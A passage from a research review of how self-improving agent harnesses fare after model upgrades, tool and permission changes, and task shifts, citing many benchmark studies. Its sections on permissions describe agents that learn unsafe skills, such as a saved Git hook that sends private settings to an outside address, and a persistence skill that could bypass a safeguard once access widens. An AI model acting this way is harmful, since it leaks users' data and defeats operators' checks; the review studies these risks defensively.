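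Weak baselines explain some of the variation, because a model that fails often leaves more for a change to fix. HarnessCompass gained 8.8 points on held-out tasks with GPT-5.4, equal to 18% of the baseline failures. With Sonnet, which had a higher baseline, it gained 3.4 points. The same proportion of Sonnet's failures would have been 5.4 points, so the higher baseline explains most of the difference, but not all.

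But a low baseline doesn't guarantee a gain. The two new models in the VERSE experiment had the lowest baselines in the table, 13.9% and 28.1%, and most harnesses didn't improve their scores. In the MemoHarness experiment, GLM-5 and GPT-4.1 both started at 50.0%, yet one gained 23.3 points and the other 3.8. Among the three models from other families that ran AHE's harness, Gemini had the lowest baseline and the smallest gain. These results fit the tool-fix explanation better, because in that explanation the gain depends on whether the harness addresses the particular model's failures.

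A low baseline can also be a sign that the starting harness suits the new model badly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 30 of the 60 tasks with the Mendel starting agent used by Liu and colleagues. With a different starting agent, Yang and colleagues measured 98 successes in 120 tasks, half of which appear to be the same 60. If so, that agent solved at least 38 of the shared tasks, even if it solved all the other 60. The Mendel starting agent, or the settings in which it ran, therefore seems to have lowered the model's score. V4-Pro also did worse than V4-Flash with it, which is odd. The 30-point gain on V4-Pro may largely come from removing an obstacle, much as the editor did for Qwen. A second harness, from Liu and colleagues' comparison method, supports this reading, since it gained only 5 points on the original model but 25 on V4-Pro. An operator whose current harness already works well with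 the new model should expect a much smaller gain.

Small test sets make the remaining differences hard to interpret. In the MemoHarness experiment, each of the 18 held-out tasks counts for 5.6 points, so the 8.4-point gain on the original model equals one and a half tasks, averaged over repeated runs. Huang and colleagues report no confidence intervals and present the results as evidence under one fixed protocol. Scores rose on all six models, which is stronger evidence than a gain on one. But all six attempted the same few tasks, so a harness that happened to suit those tasks could raise every model's score without helping on other tasks.

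Testing one harness on several models also doesn't show whether a second harness would transfer. AHE's results come from a single evolution run, and Yang and colleagues ran one search per model setting. Wang and colleagues ran several methods three times each on the original small model. The harnesses from one method, HarnessX, scored 26.5%, 30.9% and 27.8%, compared with 28.7% for the starting harness. A single run could therefore have made HarnessX look either helpful or harmful, even with the model unchanged.

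Operators usually move to a stronger model, but most of the experiments moved the harness to one with a lower baseline than the original. These included the three other model families in the AHE experiment, all six new models for MemoHarness, and both new models in the Mendel and VERSE experiments. The exceptions are HarnessCompass, where the baseline rose from 51.8% to 70.0% over the full benchmark, and one direction of the SelfSearch experiment, where it rose from 75.0% to 81.7%. In these two cases, the gains on fresh tasks were between 1.7 and 3.4 points. They are probably the best available guide to what an evolved harness adds after an upgrade, though they come from three harnesses.

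### Version upgrades

None of these six studies tests a frozen harness on successive versions of the same model, the change most operators face most often. The nearest controlled evidence is the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment described earlier, in which the evolved agent's gain grew when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That upgrade was unusual, though, because the starting agent did no better with the newer model and so left as many failures to fix as before.

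Evidence about individual workarounds comes from developers' engineering reports and is less encouraging. In the two Anthropic cases described earlier, the context resets and the checking agent had less to correct, or nothing, with a newer model. The reports describe what engineers observed and don't give scores with and without each component, but they identify the weakness each component made up for.

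The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a large evolved harness can keep most of its total gain after an upgrade even when several of its parts stop having any effect.

There is less evidence that old workarounds become harmful. The reversal on pytest may be a case, but it is uncertain and nobody has traced it to a particular component. The AHE experiments show how harm could arise. One evolved component makes the agent do a final check before it finishes. When *Agentic Harness Engineering* tested it without the other evolved components, the agent solved every easy task, but on hard ones it took more turns and its success rate fell slightly below the baseline. The memory, the final check and the system prompt all pushed the agent to verify its work, so with the full harness it spent turns on repeated checks and did worse on hard tasks than with the memory alone. If a new model verifies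 its work unprompted, the coding agent's rule to run the tests could cause the same duplication.

### Changes in reasoning effort

Changing a model's reasoning effort can reduce a gain even though the model's name and weights stay the same. In the AHE experiment, the gain fell from 7.3 points to 2.3, whether the effort went up or down. *Agentic Harness Engineering* attributes this partly to step and time limits that the evolution had fitted to high effort. At extra-high effort, the model thinks for longer and more of its runs exceed the time limit, which counts as a failure. At medium effort, it has time to spare but reasons less well.

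The explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by repeating the comparison at extra-high effort with a longer time limit for both harnesses. If the gain returned, the limit would be the cause, and operators could fix the problem without changing the harness. Noise could also explain the result, since 5 points is only four or five of the 89 tasks.

In SelfSearch, one evolved agent scored 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash at medium effort. At extra-high effort and with larger execution limits, it scored 82.0%, which tied the best of nine other harnesses in a public comparison. The 9-point rise reflects the new settings, and the comparison didn't include the agent's starting version, so these results don't show whether the evolved changes became more or less useful at higher effort.

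So far, the only evidence on reasoning effort comes from one harness on one model. It justifies recording the effort level in a scope declaration and treating a new level as a shift, but it is too limited to predict the size or direction of the effect.

### Changes of model family

Moves between model families have by far the most evidence. Some evolved harnesses clearly help models from other developers. The editor's effect on Qwen is the best-explained case, because the logs show the failure, the fix and the result. But an operator can't assume a gain will survive the move. In the VERSE experiment, individual results on the GitHub issues ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 7.1.

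Excluding the very small MemoHarness test, the average gain on fresh tasks has been between zero and about 4 points. With an average that small, many individual changes could have made results worse. Before a retest, operators have the most reason to be optimistic about a tool fix when the new model visibly runs into the same obstacle, and the least reason to trust an instruction written to correct the old model's behaviour, even if the instruction produced the larger gain in its original test.

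## When tools or permissions change

Even when the model stays the same, an accepted change can stop helping because operators remove a tool, alter it, replace it with another under the same name or add a better one. Permissions pose a harder problem because tests run with narrow access include none of the actions that the access ruled out. A change can therefore have an excellent record and still be untested on the actions through which it could do the most damage.

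### Tools that disappear or change

Suppose the coding agent's rule is to run the tests with a particular command, and an administrator removes that command. Each attempt to follow the rule now produces an error. The agent may find another way to run the tests, but it may also waste steps retrying or finish without running them. Other changes the agent made to itself lose their purpose. An instruction for working around a fault in a search tool does nothing once the tool is gone, but the agent still reads it in every run.

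*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a large set of tools that keeps changing. It simulates services in 42 domains and takes them through six versions. From one version to the next, the researchers rename tools or change their parameters, split one tool into several, or merge several into one. They sometimes keep the old tool alongside the new one and sometimes withdraw it, but every task remains possible. Existing methods for learning skills from experience made agents more successful at first, but the gains did not consistently last as the tools changed.

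The same researchers built STEWARD, a manager that records which tools each skill depends on and updates only the affected skills when a tool changes. Agents with STEWARD kept a higher success rate across the versions, and selective updates worked better than repeatedly rebuilding the whole skill library. This somewhat supports suspending only the acceptances that depend on an altered tool. But STEWARD is designed to keep the agent working, and the agent's overall success rate doesn't show whether any particular skill still does more good than harm.

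A tool can also change without breaking. Many agents reach outside services through MCP servers, programs that offer tools in a standard format with written descriptions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) altered tools on 123 real servers and found that even strong models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, performed significantly worse. In one case, an agent had found all the trains between two cities by calling a ticket tool directly. After a parameter description was rewritten with an instruction to look up station codes first, the agent searched only two stations. A check that compared only the tool's code might have missed the problem. A scope declaration should therefore cover the text the agent reads about each tool, including its name, description and parameters.

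An agent's stored notes on how to call a tool, like its skills, can go out of date. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) recommends tracking tool versions and checking the notes against the current interface, but says that few systems do either.

A tool change is hardest to notice when the new tool keeps the old one's name. Suppose a new test runner replaces the old one and, to save time, runs only the tests for files that the agent edited. The command still works and reports "0 failed". The coding agent follows its rule as often as before, but the rule no longer catches a repair that breaks something elsewhere. An error message would give the agent a reason to look further. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kraishan put faults into agents' tools and found that agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. Operators can guard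 against this by occasionally giving the tool a case with a known answer. For a test runner, they could plant a fault in one file that should make a test of another file fail, and check that the runner reports the failure.

There is little direct evidence about what happens to an accepted change after any of these three shifts. In July 2026, *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* listed as untested the case where a tool changes while the agent's memory and habits still fit the old interface. Qiao and colleagues have since tested part of this case with learned skills, but neither their benchmark nor *MCPEvol-Bench* takes one accepted change, alters a tool it relies on and compares the agent with and without the accepted change.

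### Tools that operators add

Adding a tool doesn't directly break an accepted change, but it can make the change unnecessary. For example, the editor tool in the earlier VERSE experiment would have made any rule about quotation marks in shell commands redundant. An old procedure can also hold the agent back even if it still works. If a skill specifies five calls and a new tool does the same job in one, an agent that follows the skill may never try the new tool. The agent's success rate stays the same, so testers can detect the loss only by comparing it with an agent that doesn't have the skill.

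Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarnessBench*, studied additions on a larger scale. They took tasks from EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark that simulates office systems, and Agents' Last Exam, which covers varied work with software. They released the tools in stages, starting with those that the most tasks need. In one sequence of calendar tasks, the agent begins with 17 tools and 41 tasks. The second stage adds 7 tools and 14 tasks, and the third adds 4 tools and 6 tasks. Every new task needs at least one of the tools just released. The benchmark has 17 sequences, some of which add skills or specialist agents instead of tools. Nothing disappears or changes after its release, so the results apply only to additions.

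In what the researchers call deployment evaluation, the agent starts afresh at each stage with no memory of earlier ones, and they test it again on all the earlier tasks. The model and the old tasks are the same, and everything the tasks require is still available. Apart from random variation, a lower score on old tasks therefore comes from the additions. The paper gives two sets of figures for this forgetting:

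| What grew | Pass rate with only what each task needs, then with everything released (EnterpriseOps-Gym) | Forgetting, opening overview | Largest forgetting, closing summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 26.0%, then 30.2% | 12.1% | 5.3% |
| Skills | 18.9%, then 18.9% | 13.8% | 4.0% |
| Specialist agents | 6.5%, then 8.8% | 46.4% | 34.7% |

The smaller figures are supposed to be maxima, but the other set exceeds them, so neither set is a reliable estimate of how much an agent would forget. The closing figures are relative falls, which can make a small change sound large. The 34.7% comes from the agent Codex on Agents' Last Exam, where it passed only about 4% of 63 tasks with every specialist available, so a fall of a third is one or two tasks.

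Extra tools can raise the overall pass rate even as the agent fails some tasks it used to solve. The agent also used almost three times as many tokens with the full set. The larger skill library made no difference to the pass rate, perhaps because agents running on GPT-5 opened almost none of the skills. When Codex with GPT-5.5 received only the relevant skills, it opened 82% of them, so a library that does no harm with one model might interfere with the next.

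The clearest example of an addition undoing something that worked comes from specialist agents. A lead agent with no tools of its own has to choose which specialists to call. As the pool of specialists grew, its choices changed by 13% on old tasks that it still solved and by 25% on those that it no longer solved. It seldom switched to a new specialist and more often stopped calling one that it needed. An accepted rule about which specialists to call could fail in the same way, even if nobody edits the rule or the specialists it names.

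Ke and colleagues also tested agents that learned from experience as their set of tools grew. The best method for tools, MemToolAgent, stores short written lessons from past tasks. It raised the pass rate on EnterpriseOps-Gym from 30.2% to 38.6%, but on Agents' Last Exam the rate was 10.1% with the lessons and 12.2% without them. To check whether learning with fewer tools had hurt performance, the researchers repeated the EnterpriseOps-Gym run with all the tools available from the start. The pass rate was 37.9%, so the early lessons apparently remained useful as tools were added.

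This is encouraging, but the agent kept updating its lessons at every stage, so the result doesn't show how a lesson accepted at the first stage would perform if left unchanged. Updating doesn't always help, either. An agent using GEPA, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions, did 28.5% worse on newly released tasks from Agents' Last Exam after updating its instructions than with the ones it had carried over. Pass rates were around 11%, so the difference is only a few tasks, but it is still a reason to test the agent with the old change, with an updated change and with neither after adding a tool.

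### A better interface can lower the score

Adding an action can make an agent worse even when the action is useful. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, to do simple web tasks with one click per decision. They then added batched clicks, which let the model make two clicks in one decision. The model could still click once at a time, but its success rate fell from 85.05% to 72.90%.

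To explain the loss, they score each combination of model and interface by its return. The return is higher when the model completes more tasks and finishes them sooner, and lower when its choices stray from those of the untrained model. The ceiling is the best return that any way of choosing actions could achieve with an interface. The mismatch is the return the model loses because its own choices differ from the best ones. So:

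return = ceiling − mismatch

With single clicks, the ceiling was 0.438 and the mismatch was 0.015, so the return was 0.423. Batched clicks raised the ceiling to 0.450, because the model could in principle finish sooner. But the model's choices no longer suited the interface, so the mismatch rose to 0.137 and the return fell to 0.313.

The researchers then trained one copy of the model further with batched clicks and another for just as long with single clicks:

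| Model | Interface in the test | Success rate | Return | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Single clicks | 85.05% | 0.423 | 0.015 |
| Original | Batched clicks | 72.90% | 0.313 | 0.137 |
| Trained further with single clicks | Single clicks | 83.37% | 0.423 | 0.015 |
| Trained further with batched clicks | Batched clicks | 88.17% | 0.431 | 0.019 |
| Trained further with batched clicks | Single clicks | 78.31% | 0.386 | 0.051 |

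The copy that adapted to batched clicks did better than the original model had ever done. Additional training alone doesn't explain this, because the other copy didn't improve. To beat the original combination, the adapted model needed a mismatch below about 0.027, which is the original mismatch plus the gain in the ceiling. Its mismatch fell to 0.019. Adapting has a drawback if operators later withdraw the batched clicks, because the adapted model would then succeed on 78.31% of tasks, compared with the original 85.05% (last row).

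Most systems that edit their own harness test each edit with a frozen model, so they would have rejected batched clicks. That would be the right decision for an operator who can't train the model. Mu and colleagues adapted only the model's weights, so their results don't show whether better instructions could remove the mismatch. But the rejection depends on the model as much as an acceptance would. If a provider releases a version that has learned to use batched clicks, operators have reason to test the rejected edit again.

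Further training doesn't always make up for the return lost when an agent's interface changes. The researchers compared six interfaces. Of the 30 possible switches from one to another, 22 lowered the frozen model's return. In 13 of those, the original return was already at least as high as the new interface's ceiling, so further training could not have improved on it. They trained the model for the other nine switches and got a higher return in seven, so the frozen test was misleading about the long-term result in seven of the 22 cases. In one of those seven, the share of completed tasks fell by half a point despite the higher return.

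In another experiment, the researchers reversed the order of the fields in the text describing each web page, without changing their content or the available actions. The best decisions stayed the same, but the model's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Presenting the actions as a list raised it slightly, to 86.0%. A tool update that only rearranges the output can therefore do more damage than one that adds a feature. These figures come from a 2-billion-parameter model trained intensively on one format, and a large general-purpose model would probably be less sensitive.

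### Models trained on one harness

A company that trains a model for its own agent can unintentionally create this sensitivity. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes the TaoLive team's work on digital presenters that answer viewers' questions during shopping broadcasts on Taobao Live. Staff add skills to the harness every week and also revise its prompts and tools. Large models could follow the changes but answered too slowly, so the team trained a smaller one. They worried that a model trained on a single version of the harness would memorize the names of skills and tools and become outdated whenever staff improved the harness.

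They tested this on 978 real questions, using the original harness and versions with changes such as renamed tools, reworded skills and reordered instructions. The first three columns of results show the average of accuracy and helpfulness on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column shows the percentage of prompts in IFEval, a general test, for which the model followed every instruction.

| Model | Original harness | Altered harnesses | Change | IFEval |
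|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the team's training | 80.3 | 75.4 | −4.9 | 81.5% |
| Trained on one harness | 89.5 | 88.2 | −1.3 | 73.8% |
| Trained on varied harnesses | 94.8 | 94.6 | −0.2 | 83.5% |

The averages only weakly support the worry that test evidence goes stale. When the harness changed, the model trained on one harness lost less than the untrained model and stayed well ahead. Its accuracy fell from 90.0 to 86.9, below the untrained model's 88.7 on the same altered harnesses. The drop on IFEval may matter more for an agent that improves itself by writing instructions, because a model that follows instructions less reliably will benefit less from the next instructions it writes.

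The best results can't be attributed to varied harnesses alone, because the third model also had general-purpose training and reinforcement learning, which the second lacked. The test also altered the harness in the same general ways as the training did, changing its form but not what it could do. The results therefore don't show how the model would handle a tool with an entirely new function.

### Actions that a narrow test never allowed

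When operators add tools to an agent, they can at least test those tools. When they widen its permissions, the old results may contain no information about the actions the agent can now take. The coding agent's operators tested its rule in a disposable container, so none of the 200 runs with the rule could have damaged a live database.

A record of zero harmful actions means little without the number of opportunities behind it. Suppose an agent has real access to a database and, in 300 independent opportunities, never deletes a record that it should keep. If the true probability of a harmful deletion is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is less than 5% when p is above about 1%, so the operators can put a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the rate. For n opportunities without a failure:

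upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

There were no opportunities in the container, so the chance of a clean record was 100% whatever the value of p. The test therefore puts no limit on the rate, and another 10,000 runs in the same container wouldn't change this.

Operators can also overcount opportunities. Suppose they run the coding agent 300 times with write access to a staging database, but only 12 of the runs involve deleting records. If nothing goes wrong, the upper limit on the rate of harmful deletions is 22%, not the 1% that 300 opportunities would give. Even a limit of 1% may be too high for an action that nobody can undo. An agent with 1,000 opportunities a month could cause 10 harmful deletions a month and stay within that limit. Establishing a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 opportunities with no failures.

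Blocked attempts provide some evidence of what an agent would do with wider access. For example, a sandbox can refuse and record the agent's deletion requests. If the agent tries to delete something it should keep, the operators learn that wider access would be dangerous. A lack of attempts is less informative, because an agent may not try an action if it has no credentials or has already been refused.

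A test that gives an agent wider access also needs a grader that checks for unwanted actions. In Qiao and colleagues' benchmark, a task counts as successful if the agent makes all the required changes to the database, even if it also makes others. That is reasonable for measuring whether agents can find the right tools, but the same grader would pass an agent that corrected one customer's address and deleted another customer's account.

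Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read customer records can't leak them by email until it can also send email. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, and adding one more tool creates 20 new pairs, not counting longer sequences. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that testing before deployment can never cover all such interactions, so safety results don't transfer reliably to real use. Operators can focus their tests on combinations that include the new permission, but they still have to guess which ones matter.

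### Learned skills under wider access

Researchers could measure the risk directly by letting an agent write skills while it has narrow access, then widening its access and comparing its behaviour with and without the skills. The closest published experiments vary what the agent has learned from, not its permissions, so they provide only indirect evidence.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines misevolution as self-improvement that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful outcomes. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies it in skills that agents wrote after a mixture of malicious and ordinary tasks. In one example, a user asks for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically during work with version control. The hook sends private settings files to an outside address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the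 team's standard. Many tasks later, in another session, a user asks only for the standard hooks. The request would be harmless without the saved skill, but with it the agent installs a hook that sends the settings out again.

The researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. In each sequence, nine malicious tasks alternated in blocks of three with nine ordinary ones. The last three tasks were also ordinary but ran in a fresh session, where only the skills carried over. The researchers tested 21 combinations of an agent and a skill-learning method. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 loaded them in the fresh session, and 15 did harm there. On average, the agents did harm in 13.1% of the tasks in the fresh session. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with ordinary ones, the rate fell to 1.5%.

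Many of these skills would probably have passed an acceptance test that measured only task completion. In 12 of the 15 harmful combinations, the agent completed more of the fresh tasks than it did without learned skills.

These experiments don't test what happens when permissions widen, and most of the harm came from earlier malicious requests. Eight of the 25 sequences come closest, because their malicious and ordinary tasks involve the same automated role and differ only in the data or capabilities they allow. The overall rates combine these eight with two other types of sequence.

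The 1.5% rate may also make skills from ordinary work look safer than they are. In another experiment with two of the combinations, Mao and colleagues measured harm in 16.0% of the fresh tasks before the agents had seen any malicious ones. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that experience from harmless tasks alone can make agents less safe in high-risk situations, which they attribute to the experience's focus on carrying tasks out. A sandbox could easily hide such a problem. A skill that teaches an agent to persist until it finishes may raise the agent's score there by helping it overcome small obstacles, but cause damage later when new credentials let the agent bypass a safeguard that stands in its way.

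Mao and colleagues also tested a safeguard called SafeEvolve. When an agent writes a skill, SafeEvolve looks for unsafe steps and deletes or narrows them. When the agent later searches for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk. In tests on one agent with two learning methods, it cut harm in the fresh session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version with additional usefulness checks had 5.3% harm and 52.0% completion. A control version based only on usefulness also cut harm, to 8.0%, and completed 72.0% of the tasks. Much of the reduction in harm may therefore come from general quality control. None of these versions can reliably recognize a step that becomes dangerous only after the agent gains new access.

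A more direct precaution is to limit each skill's access. *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission framework unrelated to the drift monitor of the same name, argues that a system should control what each skill can cause the agent to do. It lists both accidental overuse of permissions and deliberate attacks as risks. When operators widen an agent's access, they could give the new permission only to skills they have tested with it. This wouldn't work for a standing instruction, such as the coding agent's rule, because it can influence every action the agent takes.

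*SkillHarness* (2026) gives each skill limits on when the agent may safely use it. The agent learns these limits by exploring on its own, so if it explores only a sandbox, the limits can't reflect dangers the sandbox doesn't contain.

### When access narrows

Removing access prevents some harmful actions, but it can also break an accepted workflow. Suppose the coding agent's tests create temporary records in a staging database, and an administrator makes the database read-only. The tests now fail for reasons unrelated to the repair. The agent might try to fix code that was already correct, or rerun the tests until it runs out of time, so the rule that once fixed 20 failed repairs could now cause new failures.

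Losing only some of the permissions a procedure needs can be worse than losing all of them. A skill that deletes outdated records and then writes their replacements would leave gaps in the data if the agent could still delete but not write. Narrower access can also make a change pointless. A rule requiring approval before each write to production has no effect once the agent can no longer write there, although the operators may want to keep it in case the access returns.

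Some agents will recognize that a permission is missing and stop. Liu and colleagues, in their work on deployment contracts, treat a permitted refusal as a possible safe outcome but still count the work as undelivered. A retest after permissions are narrowed should likewise record separately whether the agent acted safely and whether it completed the work. If the retest scores only completed work, an agent that stops and reports the problem gets the same mark as one that deletes records and then fails.

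Narrowing an agent's permissions can also make it harder to undo an accepted change. *EvoUndo* tested whether operators could safely reverse agents' modifications to themselves in circumstances other than those in which the agents made them. Across 600 tasks, 197 modifications improved the agent's abilities but failed this test. The original set of recovery operations allowed a reversal for only 48 of them, and an expanded set allowed one for 191. The experiment varied the state of the system, not the agent's permissions. But if reversing a change means deleting a file or restoring a record, an agent that has lost the right to do so can't complete the reversal. Before narrowing an agent's access, operators should therefore identify the changes that depend on the access being removed, switch them off and reverse any lasting effects.

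## When the tasks change

An agent's tasks can change even if its model, tools and permissions stay the same. The shift may be as small as a new batch of similar repairs or as large as a move from repairing code to configuring servers. Larger shifts tend to be riskier, but size alone is a poor guide to whether a gain will hold. In one experiment a gain disappeared on new tasks from the same benchmark, while in another, gains held on a benchmark with mostly different types of task.

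### New tasks from the same benchmark

The smallest shift is from the tasks a system used to develop its changes to other tasks in the same benchmark. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the VERSE researchers, tested this with AHE in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. AHE's harness had helped several models in the experiments described earlier. The team split the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for developing the harness, 10 for choosing its best version and 34 for the final test.

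Three models solved an average of 63.2% of the test tasks, whether they used the starting harness or the evolved ones. With the evolved harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Each score is an average of two runs per task, so one run of one task counts for about 1.5 points, and none of these differences is larger than that.

When Wang and colleagues developed and tested the harness on the same 89 tasks, the average had risen from 67.6% to 69.7%. They conclude that the system overfits severely, meaning that its edits suit the tasks it was developed on. The held-out result gives no sign of a lasting gain, but the original gain was only about 2 points, and 34 tasks are too few to detect a difference that small. AHE normally also searches outside sources for harnesses tuned to the benchmark. Wang and colleagues switched this off to ensure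 that any gain came from the system's own experience, so their experiment isn't a direct replication of the one behind the 7.3-point gain in *Agentic Harness Engineering*.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether gains on reused tasks come from a better harness or just from more attempts. AHE attempts every task five times, each time with a new version of the harness, so they gave the unedited harness five attempts as well. If a task counts as solved when any attempt passes, AHE's successive versions solved an average of 79.0% of tasks and the unedited harness solved 82.0%. The whole deficit comes from GPT-5.4 mini. With the two larger models, both approaches solved about 86%. An operator who credits an edit with every task that passes at some point during development will therefore overestimate the edit's effect.

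The same study found much larger gains when agents rewrote their harness while playing a single game. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only refine its play and 77.5 when it could also write itself notes, skills and tools, with the same limit of 2,000 actions. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. One of the tools compared successive frames to find what had changed in the game. But the agents developed each harness for one game and the researchers scored it on that same game, so the gains don't show whether it would help in other games. If an operator saves such a tool for later use, it becomes a lasting change accepted on evidence from only one task.

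### A different benchmark of similar work

Xia and colleagues tested a larger shift within software engineering. They developed harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and evaluated them on the 113 tasks of another benchmark, DeepSWE. The two sets share no code repositories. Most of the 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks involve features of finished products, while two thirds of the DeepSWE tasks involve tools for programmers.

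The researchers compared four methods, giving each the same model (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), starting harness and recorded runs. Meta-Harness searches for better harness code using earlier versions, their scores and their logs. Self-Harness proposes narrow edits for recurring failures. RRSI favours a few well-supported edits and weighs their gains against stability and cost. TransHarness, the researchers' own method, writes prompts that appear only in particular situations and tell the agent to check something.

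The table gives rescues and regressions as shares of all 339 paired runs.

| Method | Success rate on DeepSWE | Rescues | Regressions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 73.2% | – | – | – |
| Meta-Harness | 69.0% | 12.7% | 16.8% | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | 73.5% | 13.3% | 13.0% | +0.3 |
| RRSI | 73.5% | 11.5% | 11.2% | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 76.4% | 13.0% | 9.7% | +3.2 |

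The four methods rescued similar numbers of failed runs but broke very different numbers of successful ones. Self-Harness rescued slightly more runs than TransHarness but gained almost nothing overall because it also caused more regressions. Run-to-run variation adds to both counts for every method, so the differences between methods are more informative than the individual figures.

Meta-Harness had gained 2.0 points on the source tasks, but an operator who accepted its harness on that evidence would have lost 4.1 points on DeepSWE. A loss of this size could partly be noise. The choice of source tasks may also help explain the reversal. Xia and colleagues deliberately chose hard tasks, which other models had solved only 7.2% of the time on average in public records. If DeepSeek also failed most of them, the source tests contained few successes for an edit to break. The starting harness succeeded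 in 73.2% of runs on DeepSWE, so the same edits could break far more successes there.

RRSI's own acceptance rule rejected every candidate, so Xia and colleagues tested the one with the highest success rate on the source tasks. An operator who followed the rule would have avoided the problem by keeping the starting harness, and would have given up only 0.3 points.

TransHarness showed a gain whose confidence interval included zero, but the researchers also tested it more widely. They measured the gain on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 using three models, each with a simple harness and with its developer's own. All 12 results were positive. The results aren't independent, because the same tasks recur, but together they are better evidence than any one of them.

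The average gain was 4.1 points on DeepSWE and 3.0 on Terminal-Bench, whose mix of task types differs much more from the source set's. However, the agents already solved about 84% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, so they had fewer failures left to fix. As a share of those failures, the gain was 19% on Terminal-Bench and 12% on DeepSWE, so by this measure the changes did no worse on the more distant benchmark.

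Xia and colleagues also labelled each task with its requirements, such as compatibility with older versions or a limit on running time. In 16 DeepSWE tasks, the combination of requirements never occurred in the source set. With DeepSeek and the simple harness, success on these tasks rose from 72.9% to 87.5%, a net gain of 7 runs out of 48, compared with 4 out of 291 on all the other tasks. Sixteen tasks are too few to show that the changes work better on unfamiliar combinations, but the result is the opposite of what memorized solutions would produce.

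### New programming languages

In their VERSE experiments, Wang and colleagues developed harnesses using only Python repositories, then tested them on 107 newer tasks, 87 of them in Go, Java, Rust or TypeScript. The starting harness solved about 25% of those 87. Harnesses developed with the four published methods scored between 1.1 points below and 4.2 points above the starting harness. When the full version of VERSE was added to the same methods, their harnesses scored 3.4 to 12.6 points above the starting harness.

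Adding VERSE improved on the original method in 16 of the 20 method-language combinations. The average gain was about 10 points in Go and Java, 4.9 in TypeScript, 4.2 in Python and 2.3 in Rust. Each language had only about 20 tasks, so the ranking of languages is unreliable, but the improvement clearly extended beyond the language in which VERSE developed the harnesses.

The tasks had much in common despite the new languages. The agent still had to find the cause of a problem in a repository and edit files to produce a change that passed hidden tests. Each task also ran in an environment with the right compilers and test programs already installed. An agent that had to install unfamiliar build tools itself would face a larger shift.

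These results suggest that an operator shouldn't treat every new programming language as a new kind of work. For the coding agent's rule, the quality of a project's tests probably matters more than its language, and a scope declaration that lists only languages would omit test quality.

### A different kind of work

Wang and colleagues also moved ten harnesses from repairing repositories to the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, keeping the model the same. Terminal-Bench grades each task by inspecting the computer's final state. The result may be a configured system or a data file instead of an edit to existing code.

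On the new tasks, all ten harnesses scored below the unmodified starting harness, which scored 37.1%. The ten averaged 32.0%, and the worst scored 27.0%. The starting harness's score may have been slightly high by chance, since a second measurement gave 36.3%, but eight of the ten were still below that figure. The average loss of about 5 points is larger than the roughly 3 points these harnesses had gained on repository tasks, so an operator who kept the changes would have been worse off than one who never accepted them.

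One of the ten was the harness with the editor tool that had helped Qwen3-Coder-480B in the earlier test of new models. It scored 34.5% on command-line tasks with its original model. Its reminders to edit a file and run the tests make sense for code repair but could distract an agent configuring a server. The researchers didn't trace the loss to the reminders, so this is only a possible cause. Still, the example shows how a change can keep working with a new model but depend on the kind of task.

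Harnesses that moved in the opposite direction did better. Ten harnesses from Terminal-Bench averaged 29.9% on repository tasks, compared with 28.7% for the starting harness. Six scored above it, three below and one the same. Command-line tasks cover a wider variety of work, which may have produced less specialized edits. These harnesses may also have contained fewer edits that mattered, since most methods had barely improved the score on Terminal-Bench.

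The researchers then allowed two more rounds of development on the new tasks, which came from Terminal-Bench. Eight harnesses edited by optimizers with fixed procedures ended between 33.0% and 37.1%, and none scored higher than the untouched harness. In two other runs, the researchers kept only the optimizer, which had revised its own methods while working on repositories, and started again from the untouched harness. These runs reached 41.2% and 39.3% in two rounds.

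This gives an operator whose agent moves to a new kind of work a reason to test the untouched harness as well as trying to repair the evolved one. The evidence that the optimizer's methods carry over is weaker. The same approach gave 27.5% and 30.9% after the move from Terminal-Bench to repositories, which was no better than continuing from the old harness. Each result also comes from a single development run.

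### Carrying over the way an agent improves

The Hyperagents experiments provide stronger evidence that a method of improvement can be useful in a new field. A hyperagent is a program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can edit both the task agent and itself. Zhang and colleagues developed hyperagents on two kinds of task: predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and writing reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated robot learns.

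They then gave the hyperagents a third kind of task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent had 50 attempts to produce a better grader, and its median improvement over five runs was zero. Hyperagents with experience of the other two fields produced substantially better graders. When the researchers separated the experienced meta agent from the experienced task agent, they found that nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. The hyperagents' improvements to themselves included keeping a lasting memory and tracking the performance of earlier versions, which are useful for any task.

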